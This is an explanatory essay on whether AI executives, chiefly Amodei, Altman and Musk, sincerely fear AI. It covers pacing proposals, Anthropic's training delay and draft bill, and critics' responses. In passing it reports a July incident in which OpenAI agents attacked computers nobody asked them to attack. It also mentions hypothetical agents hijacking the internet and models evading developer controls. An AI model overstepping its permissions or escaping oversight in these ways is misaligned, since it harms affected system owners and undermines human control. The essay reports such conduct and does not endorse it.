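Some of the executives whom Sanders and Bannon accuse of recklessness warn about AI almost as strongly as the two men do. In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk all asked for more government oversight, and President Trump, who called fears about AI a hoax, turned them down. An executive who says his product could cause a catastrophe and keeps building it looks either dishonest or reckless. Amodei answers that authoritarian governments would otherwise develop the technology first, and that a careful company near the front of the field can push its rivals toward safer practices.

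### How a warning can pay

Skeptics see several ways an executive could benefit from frightening people. A product that could end civilization sounds powerful, which appeals to customers and investors. Warnings also invite regulation, and a company with a large legal department can follow complicated rules more easily than a start-up can. And while politicians argue about extinction, they may neglect harms that have already happened.

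In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with the tobacco industry. He works for AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that studies automated decisions, and he thinks AI companies protect themselves by flooding the debate with possible future risks. The heads of several American cigarette companies chose a different method when they met in New York in December 1953 to discuss evidence that smoking was dangerous. They decided to call for more research instead of disputing the findings directly.

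Cigarette makers played down a danger that independent scientists had found, whereas AI executives emphasize one that many independent scientists also fear. These warnings have probably strengthened public demand for rules that much of the AI industry spends money to resist.

*Don't Fear AI—Fear the CEOs Behind the Curtain* (2026), an essay from the progressive journal Foreign Policy in Focus that appeared on Common Dreams in October, makes the charge of distraction most directly. It describes talk of AI ending humanity as a diversion that helps companies get favorable regulations. Any such diversion has not worked on Sanders, who now talks about extinction and jobs in the same speeches. Voters also still worry more about jobs.

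Scott (2026) compares the July letter on pacing, which employees of the leading companies signed, with another letter that promoted AI models anyone can customize. He argues that the two letters together would spread AI through the whole economy while a few companies kept the most powerful systems and helped to define the dangers and write the rules. He says this would require no secret agreement, so his argument holds even if every signer was sincere.

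Bannon thinks the danger is real. He signed a declaration calling for a ban on superintelligence, and his complaint that the companies want to "socialize all the risk" implies that there is a risk. On this view, a sincere warning makes the executives look worse, because it means they are knowingly imposing that risk on everyone else.

In late August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published an open letter warning that time was running out to prepare for a coming wave of AI-driven cyberattacks, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). The watchdog group Public Citizen replied in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* that the same industry was fighting to weaken or block critical safeguards. It called the hypocrisy "staggering and disgusting", Common Dreams reported in *Watchdog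 Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026).

The charge fits some signers better than others. Anthropic, for example, had supported several state safety laws. The companies' conduct also doesn't settle what their leaders believe, since an executive can sincerely fear cyberattacks and still lobby against a law that would cost the company money.

In November Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's company. The nonprofits want to stop the development of advanced systems that spread biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). One plaintiff is the Alliance for Secure AI, whose head had found Sanders's ban on superintelligence too extreme. Companies that publish warnings about their own products probably make such a lawsuit easier to argue, and the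 theory that the warnings are advertising doesn't account for this legal risk.

### Warnings older than the companies

Several of the executives voiced concern about AI before they had AI products to sell. In 2014 Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and in early 2015, months before the two men helped found OpenAI, Altman warned about its threat to humanity's existence. Amodei co-wrote a paper on the safety problems of AI in 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

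Early warnings can still serve ambition. OpenAI's founders attracted researchers partly by promising a safer alternative to Google, so the danger was a reason to join them from the start. Better evidence comes from people with no stake in the companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI existed that founding it seemed foolish, and that they advised Amodei against his push to build ever larger models. Their account is in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

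Yudkowsky and Soares have little faith in the executives and accuse some of them of saying one thing in blog posts and another to Congress. But they point out that the executives' dishonesty would not make AI safe. The companies clearly did not invent the fear of AI. It is harder to establish whether their leaders are as afraid as they claim, and the most useful evidence is what they have given up because of that fear.

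### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second reason was the July incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack.

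He warned against dismissing that incident just because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. He said a more capable group of agents with the same motives might, within six to 12 months, take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He estimated the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Amodei did not support a pause in 2023, when Musk and others called for one. The models of that time were so weak, he wrote, that studying them to prevent future dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Newer models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so extra time has become more useful. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

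His plan had three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Some of this would be legally difficult without the government's support.
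- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify that each side complies.

Only the proposal about evaluators bound Anthropic immediately; the rest depended on other companies and governments. Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators, and it let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examine its internal data and interview its staff. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so he was not yet offering to give up much.

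Altman and Musk reacted favorably to the proposal within days, while Sanders called it a start but not enough. Dave Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives cause a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he noted that Amodei's own company was winning that race. Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares, while promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in the lead has an interest in a rule that makes everyone slow down together, because rivals then cannot overtake it. Karpf also asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, which is a fair question even if Amodei is sincere.

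### The November delay

Amodei went further on November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, and evaluators inside every leading company. It would let the government block the training or use of models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

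He also announced that Anthropic, without waiting for a law, had postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei said he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. The company would use the time mainly to protect its models from theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how well their behavior matches what people intend.

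As an experiment, Anthropic planned to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the field before using it for research on more capable ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It had also paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures caught up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

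Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That makes it a sacrifice for Anthropic, but the benefit to everyone else may be much smaller. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, although its forecasters thought their model slightly underestimated the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the big training run waits.

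The 14-day wait would do more. Lifland's group expects that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

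The two estimates agree partly because both use the AI Futures Project's model. Both also forecast something that has never happened. But by Gould and Bostock's figures, even a 60-day wait would gain about four months, far short of the year or two that Amodei said would make a real difference. He did propose letting a government agency lengthen the wait substantially.

Others who share Amodei's fears were scornful. In September the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. After the November essay, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85. Lifland's group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Amodei still considers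 a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

### Words and actions

An insincere executive can write an essay warning about AI as easily as a sincere one. A warning is more convincing when the executive gives something up, especially something that a person who didn't believe the warning would keep. By this standard, the AI companies have a mixed record.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, just as the dangers it had described were getting closer, it rewrote the policy and loosened that promise. Its main reason, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was that the danger depends on what every leading developer does, and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. This is a reasonable argument, but the company could have made it in 2023.

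Nine months later Anthropic did slow down alone, but only for a few weeks, and its general pace is still very fast. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year before, largely with the help of AI.

The pause on releases is probably a larger sacrifice for Anthropic than the pause on training, because the company gives up sales it could be making now. But it can still use unreleased models for its own research after 14 days, so the release pause restricts customers more than it does Anthropic.

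Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, closing at $106.45. One day's price is poor evidence, since other news may have moved it, but a step that would badly hurt the business would not normally raise the share price.

Anthropic made its largest sacrifice when it refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and lost its federal contracts. This is good evidence that its leaders will give up money for a principle, but the dispute was about how a government uses AI and had little to do with AI escaping human control.

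OpenAI has done less that outsiders can check. Altman said the July incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced the company to pause its model training, Axios reported. He said on a podcast that companies might have to slow AI development so that society could prepare. OpenAI still released Astra in early September. It later adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, but unlike Anthropic, it does not appear to have announced a delay with specific dates.

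Of the three executives, Musk has the weakest record of acting on his warnings. He signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and incorporated his own AI company the same month. He gave up nothing, though he may have been sincere and decided that he could not stop the others.

Companies could also make their slowdowns easier to verify. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that an earlier round of temporary changes was "a good first step". He wanted slowdowns to be predictable and to cover every leading company, and he thought serious preventive controls were still missing.

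### Anthropic's draft bill

If a company sincerely wants strict rules, it should ask legislators for them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Anthropic's framework of the same name opposed federal preemption of state laws unless Congress passed rules at least as strong as the company's own proposals.

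Anthropic then privately gave a few congressional offices a draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes these terms.

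Safety advocates objected less to the threshold than to how hard it would be to act on. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, set out the main complaints:

- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators.
- The court would have to consider how a block would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nothing told it to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.
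- Evaluators would certify themselves, and the companies could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- Federal law would replace state laws on the most advanced AI, including those of California and New York. State courts and legislatures could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft bill made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model. The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set or update safety standards, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. That is an odd arrangement to want for someone who thinks political institutions move slowly.

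Hashim thought the bill was better than the main bipartisan alternative, the FRONTIER Act, on security inside the companies and on the risks of automated AI research. After its dispute with the administration over federal contracts, Anthropic had reason to fear a government with broad powers to block its products. But a company that expects a catastrophe should fear a weak regulator too, and the draft protected Anthropic much better against an overreaching regulator than against a weak one.

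Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company's draft bill left out some of what Anthropic wanted because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

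Amodei took a different position in his November essay. He wrote that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not shield companies from lawsuits. The government would use an administrative process to decide whether to block a model, and government agencies or organizations they licensed would do the testing. These positions are much closer to what the critics had asked for in October. Amodei may have been persuaded, or Anthropic may have adopted them because the draft had embarrassed it.

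Altman's support for regulation has also varied. In September 2026 he asked for oversight, little more than a year after he warned senators against mandatory approval of new models and OpenAI sought protection from state laws.

### What a sacrifice can reveal

Even a real sacrifice is imperfect evidence of someone's motives, as Amodei's account of his "Race to the Top" strategy suggests. He writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they rejected, and that those companies then become much more interested in the same practice. If this is true, caution helps Anthropic hire the best researchers, so it recovers some of what it gives up. Amodei is open about this, and the public benefits whatever his reasons are.

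Continuing to build AI does not prove that an executive's warnings are insincere. He may believe that AI could kill everyone but think that stopping alone would only give a less careful rival the lead.

*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, by Soares, posting as So8res (2026), argues that expecting to build something so dangerous more safely than others is not a good enough excuse for building it. Soares isn't sure whether doing so for that reason is moral, but he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the situation that forces the choice. He notes that when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject.

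Amodei's answer to Cooper is hard to reconcile with the view that the warnings are advertising. The question gave him an opportunity to sell Claude by frightening a large audience, but he avoided repeating a frightening sentence that one of his own researchers, Evan Hubinger, had written. Soares complains that Amodei makes the danger sound smaller than his colleagues believe it is, which would suit a company about to sell shares.

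Amodei's warnings seem sincere in substance, but commercial interests also affect how strongly he states them and what he does about them. The evidence for Altman is thinner, because OpenAI has given up less in public. What the companies do in January will be a better test than either man's statements. If Anthropic extends its delay while OpenAI releases a stronger model, that sacrifice will be much harder to explain as marketing.
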